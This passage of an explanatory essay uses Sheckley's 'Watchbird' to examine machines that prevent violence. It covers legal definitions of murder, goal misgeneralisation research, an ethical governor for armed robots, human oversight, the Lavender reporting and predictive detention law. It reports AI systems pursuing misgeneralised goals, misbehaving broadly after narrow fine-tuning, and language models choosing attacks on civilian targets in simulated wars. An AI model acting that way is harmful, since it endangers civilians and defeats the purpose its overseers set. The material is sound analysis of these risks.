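| Conduct | An act, or a failure to act by someone with a duty | Acts of violence only |
| Intent | To kill or cause really serious harm | Not mentioned |
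| Unlawfulness | No justification, such as self-defence | Not mentioned |

The victim is the easiest element to correct, since a camera can usually distinguish a person from a fish. Omissions are harder because they count as murder only when the killer had a duty to act. In 1918 an English court upheld the murder convictions of a father and his partner who had starved his seven-year-old daughter. A watchbird would not have stopped them, because it would have had to detect that the child was in their care and that they were withholding food rather than failing to find any.

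Identifying intent takes judgement, because a surgeon and a murderer can make the same cut. But a machine that interrupts attacks can work with a rough estimate of intent, just as a police officer can pull a knife out of someone's hand without first working out whether the stabbing would have been murder or manslaughter.

Self-defence is a much bigger problem. Suppose the grocer had drawn a pistol when Dinelli tried to rob him. The watchbird would have found two frightened men aiming guns at each other, and protecting the right one would have required knowing how the quarrel began. English law allows a person to use force that is reasonable in the circumstances as he honestly believes them to be, so whether the grocer's force was lawful would depend partly on what he believed, which no camera can record.

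Even judges disagree about when necessity can justify killing. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, and rejected their plea that they would otherwise have starved. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins because both would have died without the operation, although it was certain to kill the weaker girl. The three judges reached the same result by different reasoning, so a programmer who wanted to write that exception into a machine would have had to choose which judge's reasoning to follow.

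### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that every general rule eventually runs into trouble of this kind. His famous 1958 example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought that such a rule has a *core* of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a *penumbra* of doubtful ones, which might include bicycles (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). In doubtful cases a judge has to use discretion, much as a legislator would.

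Hart called this feature of rules their *open texture*. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he also says that it is limited because most people can recognise a particular act as belonging to a general class. Law has to refer to such classes of people and acts, and it works only because most people have this ability, which the watchbirds lack even though they have the general words.

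A longer definition may not help. In *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, the legal philosopher Brian Bix reads Hart as mainly making a point about policy, which is that people should apply rules with room for discretion. On this reading, a definition of murder that settled every case in advance would be unwise even if someone could write it, because it would also settle cases nobody had thought about.

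The American scholar Lon Fuller objected that it can be unclear how to apply a rule even in its core cases. He imagined patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it isn't clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing what it is for. The watchbirds' surgeon is a similar case, because the words of their rule clearly cover him but stopping him defeats its purpose.

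Gelsen and Macintyre have a similar disagreement. Macintyre thinks it would be enough to tell the machines that some things that look like murder are not. Gelsen answers that the machines would first have to know "just why and what murder is". A list of exceptions would have saved the surgeon's patient, but nobody would have thought to include ignition keys.

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit, from *standards*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Lawmakers decide in advance exactly what a rule forbids, whereas someone applying a standard looks at the facts of the case before deciding what it required. The law of self-defence consists largely of standards.

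An ordinary program needs rules, so its engineers would have to turn "reasonable force" into something like "stun anyone who has pointed a gun at a person for half a second". A machine following that rule would stun actors acting out a shooting and fail to stop a man about to push his wife off a roof. The engineers could instead train a machine on thousands of scenes that people have labelled. It might then apply something closer to a standard like "reasonable force", but nobody would have written that standard down, and it might not be the one the engineers had in mind.

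### When the training was right and the machine is wrong

A trained machine can go wrong even if every label was correct. *Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a machine learns a goal that matches the intended one during training, and keeps competently pursuing it when the two no longer match. The idea comes from two papers published in 2022. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) named it in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which began as a draft in 2021.

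Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end, although it had only received a reward for reaching the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the program much more likely to go to the coin.

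An experiment by Shah and colleagues is closer to the watchbirds. Their program had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into them. They trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. In the longer games, it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but kept collecting them at the expense of the apples. Programs trained on games of 100 steps, which included quiet periods, did not have this problem.

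The watchbirds' attack on the surgeon is a different kind of failure. Their definition is an imperfect stand-in for what people wanted, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls *goal misspecification*. Their extension of "living organism" to cars looks more like misgeneralisation, though only loosely, since nobody trained them with rewards. One system can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

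A city might not notice that its robot has misgeneralised. Suppose engineers train the robot on recordings in which everyone who points a gun is an attacker. A robot that has learned to stop attackers and one that has learned to stop anyone pointing a gun will score the same on these recordings, but only the second will stun a grocer who points a gun in self-defence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training cannot distinguish between two goals that differ substantially in new situations, it may produce a machine that pursues the wrong one in those situations.

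Researchers have made some progress on preventing programs from learning the wrong goal. A program's *regret* on a level is the gap between its score and the best possible score. Regret is high on levels where the learned goal leads the program astray, so a training method that seeks out high-regret levels will use them more often than random selection would. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that such methods were more robust in simple grid worlds than standard training on random levels, though they did not always find the policy the researchers wanted.

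Retraining may leave old goals in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 programs to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They tested each program in 276 new settings with two objects to choose from. A simple ranking of the objects predicted about 90 percent of the choices. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even when they had nothing to do with the second goal. If larger systems behave the same way, a military robot that a police force buys and retrains may keep preferences from its military training.

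Language models have related problems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent fetched a key and unlocked a door in every trial, but useless objects that looked like goals also influenced it. The paper suggests this is because keys usually mean progress in the games a model has read about. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites studies in which further training on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made a model misbehave much more widely.

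Making the machine cleverer does not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a machine with the wrong goal may do more harm if it gets better at planning. Checking each step of its reasoning may not be enough either. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this method comes mostly from mathematics and does not show that checking steps can detect a machine pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

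Most of these experiments use toy mazes and games, and none tests an armed robot, so they give little idea of how often such a robot would misgeneralise. They do show that if the tests resemble the training, it can pass every test and still have learned the wrong thing.

### A machine that can only say no

One response is to leave the learning unchanged and put a fixed check between it and the weapon. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argues that armed robots could behave better than soldiers, designed such a check with two colleagues. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the check, which is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The check can only block an attack that the robot's other software has proposed, or make it less destructive.

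The governor turns the sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and compares them with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders. A single match blocks the attack. If nothing matches, the governor checks whether the orders require an attack, and the robot holds its fire if they don't. Finally, the governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for an option that keeps the expected damage acceptable, given how important the target is. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

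Arkin and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation. In one test, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected positions that would have damaged the buildings but chose one that might have killed the people in the taxi.

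A governor would have prevented most of what goes wrong in *Watchbird*. A single rule against using force except in defense of a human being, kept where the learning circuits could not change it, would have protected the fishermen, the farmers and the drivers, but not the surgeon, whose patient was human.

The governor depends entirely on sensor data. Arkin and colleagues call it a "major assumption" of their research that a robot can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. If the software classifies a plumber's drill as a pistol with high confidence, the governor will have no reason to block the use of force. Their examples also suit the method unusually well because hospitals and cemeteries are on maps, whereas a governor for police work would need to determine who started a fight.

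The demonstrations show that the logic works on scenes its designers chose, with invented figures for weapons and damage. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department would use his design. He has since told Robohub that his group is adapting the governor for health care.

### Language models and the laws of war

Sheckley's engineers had to define "murder" for their machine, which had no other way of knowing what the word meant. A modern language model has learned from an enormous number of examples of how people use the word and is unlikely to mistake a parked car for a victim, but a system that can state a rule correctly does not always follow it.

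In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether language models obey one of the plainest rules of war, the ban on attacking civilians. He ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, six copies of the same model played six countries in a 14-turn air war. Every turn, each country chose three of 30 possible actions, ranging from diplomacy to bombing a refugee camp.

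All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA-3.1 did so in 66.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 percent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. The models also became more destructive as the crises went on. For strikes on civilian sites and on sites with both civilian and military uses, estimated civilian deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

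With six countries, 14 turns and three actions each, a simulation contains up to 252 choices. Even LLaMA-3.1 therefore picked a civilian target in only about 1.4 percent of them. That error rate would be excellent in an exam on the laws of war, but most of the model's simulations still included a probable war crime.

Drinkall acknowledges limits to these results. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. He based the casualty figures on a handful of past attacks and meant them only for comparing models. Newer models have since replaced all three. The study did not compare the models with humans, so it cannot show that officers would have done better. It does show that the choice of model matters, since LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini-2.5.

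### Settling for seven murders in ten

Gelsen would have accepted watchbirds without learning circuits, which could stop 70 percent of murders. In a country with 10,000 murders a year, that could leave 3,000 people to be killed, and a supporter of learning circuits can fairly ask him what he would tell their families.

His best answer is that a machine whose definition can grow might kill far more people than it saves. Suppose a nationwide crop failure like the one in the story would kill a million people. Letting the machine learn is then worth the risk only if the chance of such a disaster is below 0.3 percent a year, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance to within a factor of ten. The wider definition also loses its advantage in preventing murders. If homicide ends up 50 percent higher than before the watchbirds, the country has 15,000 murders a year, compared with 3,000 under the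 machine Gelsen wanted.

But a machine that never changes would eventually stop fewer than 70 percent of murders. It would miss calm killers like Greco, so anyone who wanted a rival dead would have a good reason to hire one. The police would need to update the machine, but they could do this without letting it learn on the street. They could collect records of the murders it missed, retrain it in a laboratory, and run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes. People could then review every scene in which the two versions disagreed. The new version might still fail in a situation nobody had recorded, but the reviewers would probably notice if a watchbird had begun to protect spiders.

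Defenders of machines reply that human officers are not predictable either. American courts judge an officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer would have done, and two reasonable officers can disagree about that. Judges have far more time to decide than police officers, yet in the New York bail study some released many more defendants than others. People are also hard to audit. A city can test a robot on 10,000 recorded scenes in one night and repeat the test after every update, but it can't do this with an officer. An officer who is asked why she fired may also sincerely give the wrong reason.

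This reply is strong when the cases are familiar. If a robot stuns black men more often than white men who behave the same way, a test on recorded scenes can reveal it, and engineers can try to correct it. Testing an officer this way would be slow, and she could easily tell what was being tested.

The reply is weaker where the cases are new. Officers mostly disagree about cases in Hart's penumbra, such as whether a man reaching into his jacket is going for a gun. They rarely make mistakes in the core, and would not mistake a driver for a murderer because he switched off his engine. The watchbirds made that sort of mistake, and an audit would miss it unless the test cases included a parked car. A city that wants to use a machine should therefore start with cases where a simple rule almost always gives the same answer as ordinary judgement, such as someone shooting at children in a corridor.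 It should not yet use a machine to choose between two people who are aiming at each other.

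## Does a human who approves the machine's decision stay responsible?

The usual compromise is that the machine recommends an action and a person decides. A judge sees a risk score before she sets bail, and a pilot in Austin decides whether a school's drone should ram a gunman. A city could also have a person decide the cases its robots handle badly, such as two people aiming at each other. This seems to answer several objections, because someone considers the individual case and can answer for a mistake, but it works only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation and stop it.

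### What counts as control

Campaigners and diplomats often demand *meaningful human control* over weapons, but for years few of them could say exactly what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, adapted from a theory of free will.

One condition, which they call *tracking*, is that the people and the software together must respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. For example, the attack would stop if children walked into the target area. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly failed this condition because it was actually detecting snow in the background.

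The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her to account for it. Suppose a robot's programmers know that it confuses drills with pistols but think the police are responsible for its use. The police chief accepts responsibility but believes that the robot hardly ever makes mistakes. No one person meets both requirements, so the robot is outside meaningful human control even though everyone meant well.

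On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, having a person at the trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a commander could keep control without this if she understood the weapon and used it only where it worked, though they doubt that commanders yet have the necessary training. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, however, causes the attack without meaningfully controlling it. Control also doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians is guilty because she is in control of it.

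Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to approve a strike on a man whom a program has identified as a fighter. Her screen shows his name, his sex and a score. It would look the same if he were a fighter's cousin who had borrowed a phone, so her approval doesn't track the most important fact, whether he is a fighter. She also doesn't meet the tracing condition unless she knows how often the program is wrong.

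The officer may still be responsible for an earlier choice. A drunk driver can be responsible for a crash he was too drunk to avoid, because he chose to drink. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. An officer who volunteered to approve strikes at this speed bears some responsibility. If she had no say, the responsibility mostly belongs to whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

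### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in two sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call (Fortune, 2024), that the Israeli army had worked in much this way in Gaza. His investigation concerned Lavender, an AI system that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source called himself a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

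+972 Magazine says the officers did this although they knew that Lavender misidentified some people. The investigation put the error rate at about 10 percent. An officer could approve 1,000 names in less than six hours, and about 100 of them would be wrong. Checking that each target was male would catch few of these mistakes, since a man misidentified because he shared a militant's name would pass the check.

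The Israeli military disputes this account. According to the AI Incident Database, the military "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. It had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that the military describes the system as a tool for managing intelligence that only points out correlations in the data.

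In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite later Washington Post reporting and think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They read the army's use of Lavender as a reflection of how much certainty its commanders chose to require. The public evidence is mostly anonymous officers' accounts and the military's own statements, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

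Analysts may not have had time to examine every target, even if a rule required them to. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence official who said that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". RUSI suggests that if the reviews were as hurried as the reports claim, the likely causes were tiredness, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own evidence contradicts it.

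The two accounts differ on what the analysts did, but in both, the commanders bear most of the responsibility. If analysts approved names in 20 seconds, their superiors allowed it, and if commanders accepted a known rate of error, they made the important decision before any analyst saw a name. Radeljić, a fierce critic of Israel, argues in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) that such systems divide responsibility for the killing until nobody fully bears it. Others have said much the same of ordinary air strikes. An army can reduce this danger by recording who set the threshold and who decided how long each review should take.

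### Feeling responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects a supervisor's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people watched videos of ten flights by a delivery drone. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. It removed only unsuitable actions, so the best one always remained. On the tenth flight, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

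People with only one available action felt less responsible for that crash than people in the other groups. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. People with one option also made better decisions on the first nine flights, while cutting the options from six to two brought no detectable improvement. So the only restriction that made the drone safer also made its supervisors feel less responsible. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly, which suggests that they did not simply shift the blame.

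This experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, yet people who had been given a choice felt more responsible for it. A company could exploit this by adding a second button that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues call such options "pseudo-choices" and say that oversight based on them should not satisfy the law. People can also feel less responsible than they are. An officer who had ten minutes and a full file, but approved a strike without reading it, is responsible for the result even if she doesn't feel responsible.

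Feelings still matter if they change how people behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent chose full honesty when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Not having to tell the machine to lie probably made cheating easier. Cheating for small sums is very different from killing, but a police chief might similarly set a robot to "maximum public safety" and get violence that she would never have ordered explicitly. The vague instruction would not make her any less responsible for that violence.

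### Following bad advice

Even a supervisor who feels responsible may trust the machine too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 135 and 423 people, that simulated a drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with the symbol of an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random, but it had told them only that it could make mistakes.

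| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot disagreed with people half the time, and they almost never changed their answers when it agreed. Its advice therefore reduced their accuracy across all rounds of the second experiment from 65 percent to about 53 percent, barely better than chance.

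"Overtrust" may be a slightly harsh word. The participants were unsure of their own memories, never learned which answers were right, and had been told that the robot was programmed to process images, so deferring to it was not foolish. People become warier when they can see a robot's mistakes. In de Visser, Krueger and Topoglu (2026), 50 people talked and made decisions with a humanoid robot called Pepper, and grew more suspicious of it when it interrupted them or made illogical suggestions. Overtrust is therefore likely to be worst where errors stay hidden, as they do when a court detains someone because of a forecast.

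People also seem to follow wrong advice less often when they can check it. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails. On the easier rounds, the picture showed everything needed to check the advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9 percent. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent, far lower than in the drone war. But the two groups took the test three years apart, and the cadets were better at identifying aircraft to begin with. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but it is still uncertain whether the cadets' training explains it.

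People can also make a fatal mistake by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

People defer to human advisers as well as to machines. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 military cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then decided how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, and so did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the adviser recommended protecting civilians.

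A general who follows bad advice from a colonel remains responsible for her decision, so bad advice from a machine can hardly be enough to excuse her. If the colonel was careless, he shares the blame. When the advice comes from a machine, which cannot share blame, the people who built it may share it instead.

### What judges do with a score

Judges have much more time than an officer approving a strike, and they often depart from risk scores. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of these scores in felony sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Defendants with high scores received longer sentences than before and those with low scores received shorter ones, but there was no solid evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whose age gave them high scores.

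This looks like an error only if the aim is to predict crime. Many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old man who does the same thing. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the judges were tracking a moral reason that the score leaves out.

Other departures from the score are harder to defend. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better. So some judges have knowledge that the algorithm lacks, but a court would need careful statistics to identify them.

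*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result, from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial compared cases in which the judge saw a risk score with cases in which the judge did not. Seeing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The two studies differed in their courts, tools and definitions of a mistake, so neither shows that judges in general add or remove errors.

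Both studies show judges making their own decisions. A judge who reads the file, hears the defendant and then follows the score is responsible for the detention in every ordinary sense. If she approves every recommendation without considering the case, she is responsible mainly for failing to consider it.

### Blame for whoever is nearest

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied blame in aviation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

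In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian in time, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since she had been looking at her phone and might have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always works and taking over within seconds when it doesn't, which people do badly.

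An officer who approves strikes could easily take the blame for failures elsewhere in the system. Her name is on the approval, while the choice of training data and the pressure to work quickly may not appear in any record. If she could not have known that the target was wrong, punishing her is unfair and does not fix the cause of the error.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. In his view, the policies then do harm, because they reassure the public about flawed algorithms and shift responsibility from the officials who chose them to the staff who use them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts. This seems right,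 and it puts the burden on the people with the power to change the system. It would also rule out some machines that would save lives, if nobody could show that human supervision of them worked. A city could still argue that such a machine was safe enough without a supervisor, but it would have to do so openly.

### Skills that people stop using

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor treats moral judgement as a skill that people acquire by practice. If machines make most of the hard decisions, people get less practice, and those who are supposed to correct the machines gradually lose the ability to do it. A police officer who repeatedly talks down frightened men with knives learns things about them that she could not learn by approving a robot's proposals.

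The best evidence on whether relying on AI weakens people's abilities concerns technical skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth of the kind the study counted in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before they began using AI. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. Moral judgement may also fade differently from the ability to spot a growth.

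Vallor's argument applies less well to killing than to most police work, because few officers get much practice at deciding whether to kill. They prepare for it in training, and a city could keep that training after it bought robots. Officers use other skills every day, such as talking to people, waiting and noticing that something is odd, and they would lose practice in these if robots answered most calls. A city could keep its supervisors in practice by having them spend part of each month on patrol.

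### How to tell whether oversight works

A defender of the compromise can accept most of these findings but reply that they describe badly designed oversight. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) proposes machines that estimate when a person is trusting them too much and respond.

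Telling people to be sceptical of a machine's advice may not work. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified shapes with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. People also need some way to tell good advice from bad, such as a second camera or time to read the file.

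Evidence that oversight works would have to show that the supervisor stops the machine's mistakes without stopping too many of its correct decisions. Suppose a robot proposes to shoot 1,000 people, of whom 900 are about to kill someone and 100 are harmless. A supervisor who approves everything prevents no mistakes. One who blocks 60 of the 100 mistakes and 45 of the 900 correct proposals saves 60 harmless people but lets 45 attackers go on to kill. If each attacker kills one person, she saves 15 innocent lives overall. If her hesitation also gave another 20 attackers time to kill, more innocent people would die with her than without her.

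The comparison also has to include the machine alone and the human alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did better on some kinds of task, so a city would have to test its own combination.

Real mistakes may be too rare, or too hard to recognise, to provide the figures quickly. Airports have a similar problem with guns in luggage, so they insert false images of weapons into the scanner's display to see whether staff notice. A police force could likewise mix recorded scenes into a supervisor's training shifts, some showing attackers and others showing harmless people, such as plumbers holding drills. The recordings would have to look like live cases, and the supervisor should have no more time to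 decide than she gets on duty. If she blocks force against the harmless people no more often than against the attackers, her approval adds no judgement to the machine's, and the city should change her job or stop telling the public that a human decides.

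## What does the law allow when a machine predicts a crime?

American and European law both let officials act on a prediction that someone will commit a crime, but neither generally lets them imprison a person because of a prediction alone. American courts have mostly asked whether the person got a fair hearing. European lawmakers also ask how much of the decision a machine made, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned some predictions.

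### Detention before trial

The leading American case on detaining people as dangerous is *United States v. Salerno* (1987). In 1984, Congress had allowed federal judges to hold people before trial because they were dangerous, not only because they might flee. Prosecutors used the new law against Anthony Salerno, whom they called the boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, one of his captains. An appeals court ruled that the Constitution forbids locking people up simply to prevent future crimes. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three.

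Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion treats this detention as regulation, not punishment, because Congress meant it to protect the public and it was not excessive for that purpose. He pointed out that the government could already detain enemy aliens in wartime and mentally ill people who were dangerous. He also relied heavily on the law's safeguards. The law covers only people arrested for serious offences. The defendant can have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. Prosecutors must show by clear and convincing evidence that no condition of release would keep others safe. The judge must give written reasons for detention, and the defendant can appeal at once. Rehnquist wrote that liberty is "the norm" and that detention before trial is a "carefully limited exception".

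The Court said little about how accurate a prediction has to be. Salerno and Cafaro had challenged the whole law, so they needed to show that it could never operate fairly, and the Court did not examine the forecasts about them. It repeated an earlier remark that there is "nothing inherently unattainable" about predicting crime, which is true but doesn't help a judge decide whether a particular prediction is good enough.

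Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the distinction between regulation and punishment would justify almost anything. Under it, Congress could find that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime and impose a night-time curfew on all of them as a regulation. Rehnquist's safeguards partly address this objection, since the law he upheld requires an arrest and an individual hearing. Marshall also reported that prosecutors had argued no condition could make it safe to release Cafaro, but agreed to his release on a $1 million bond after he became an informant.

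Other rulings limit detention when there is no criminal charge. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not keep a man who was no longer mentally ill in a psychiatric hospital just because he was dangerous. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), it let Kansas confine a child molester after his prison term, but the law required both past sexual violence and a mental abnormality. A sane man with a high risk score and no pending charge fits none of these cases.

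### Predicting violence in order to choose a death sentence

Texas asks jurors to make the prediction themselves. After the Supreme Court struck down Texas's death penalty in 1972, the state passed a law requiring jurors who had convicted someone of capital murder to decide whether there was "a probability" that he would commit violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. *The Case That Made Texas the Death Penalty Capital* (The Marshall Project, 2021) describes this as predicting the future. Jurors had to be sure of the probability beyond a reasonable doubt, but the law set no minimum for it.

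The test case was *Jurek v. Texas* (1976). Jerry Jurek, 22, had killed a ten-year-old girl. To show that he would be dangerous, prosecutors called witnesses who said he had a bad reputation. His father testified that Jurek had always worked and helped to support his family. The jury found him dangerous, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his death sentence. Three justices reasoned that judges and parole boards predict behaviour every day, and that it was enough for the jury to have all the relevant information about the defendant.

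Seven years later, in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how bad that information could be. Thomas Barefoot had murdered a police officer. His four earlier convictions, for drugs and illegal guns, were all nonviolent. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him heard a description of his history and testified that he would be violent again. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury took an hour to agree that Barefoot would be violent again.

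The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times out of three. Justice White, writing for the majority, did not dispute this, but noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong about dangerousness, "only most of the time". He argued that if ordinary jurors may predict violence, it makes little sense to stop psychiatrists from offering an opinion. He added that the defence can call its own experts to expose a bad opinion, though Barefoot's lawyers had called none at his trial.

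Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that jurors tend to trust anything that looks scientific, and that psychiatrists had no special skill at predicting violence. Anyone with the right statistics, he noted, could do at least as well. This makes the ruling more troubling here, because if the Constitution allows a psychiatrist's guess, it is hard to see why it would forbid a risk score, which is usually more accurate. Even the British model for serious violence, which was right about one man in five, would be only somewhat worse than the psychiatrists' record of one in three, and it could be admitted without exaggerating its accuracy.

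A serious reply to the charge that Texas kills people for future crimes is that the prediction only spares people. Everyone it concerns has already committed a murder for which the state could execute him, and a jury that doubts he is dangerous saves his life. But if the predictions are mostly wrong, they are a poor way to choose which murderers live.

Later evidence suggests that these predictions are wrong even more often than the psychiatrists said. In 2004 the Texas Defender Service, which represents prisoners facing execution, looked at 155 cases in which experts had predicted the defendant would be dangerous. Only 5 percent of these prisoners had seriously assaulted anyone. The figure doesn't show how they would have behaved if free, because guards and locked doors prevented some violence, but the alternative to execution was also prison. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's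 *Experts Say Texas Future Dangerousness Concept Is Based on Junk Science*, Grigson testified in 167 capital cases, and the psychologist Mark Cunningham thinks juries cannot predict dangerousness at all.

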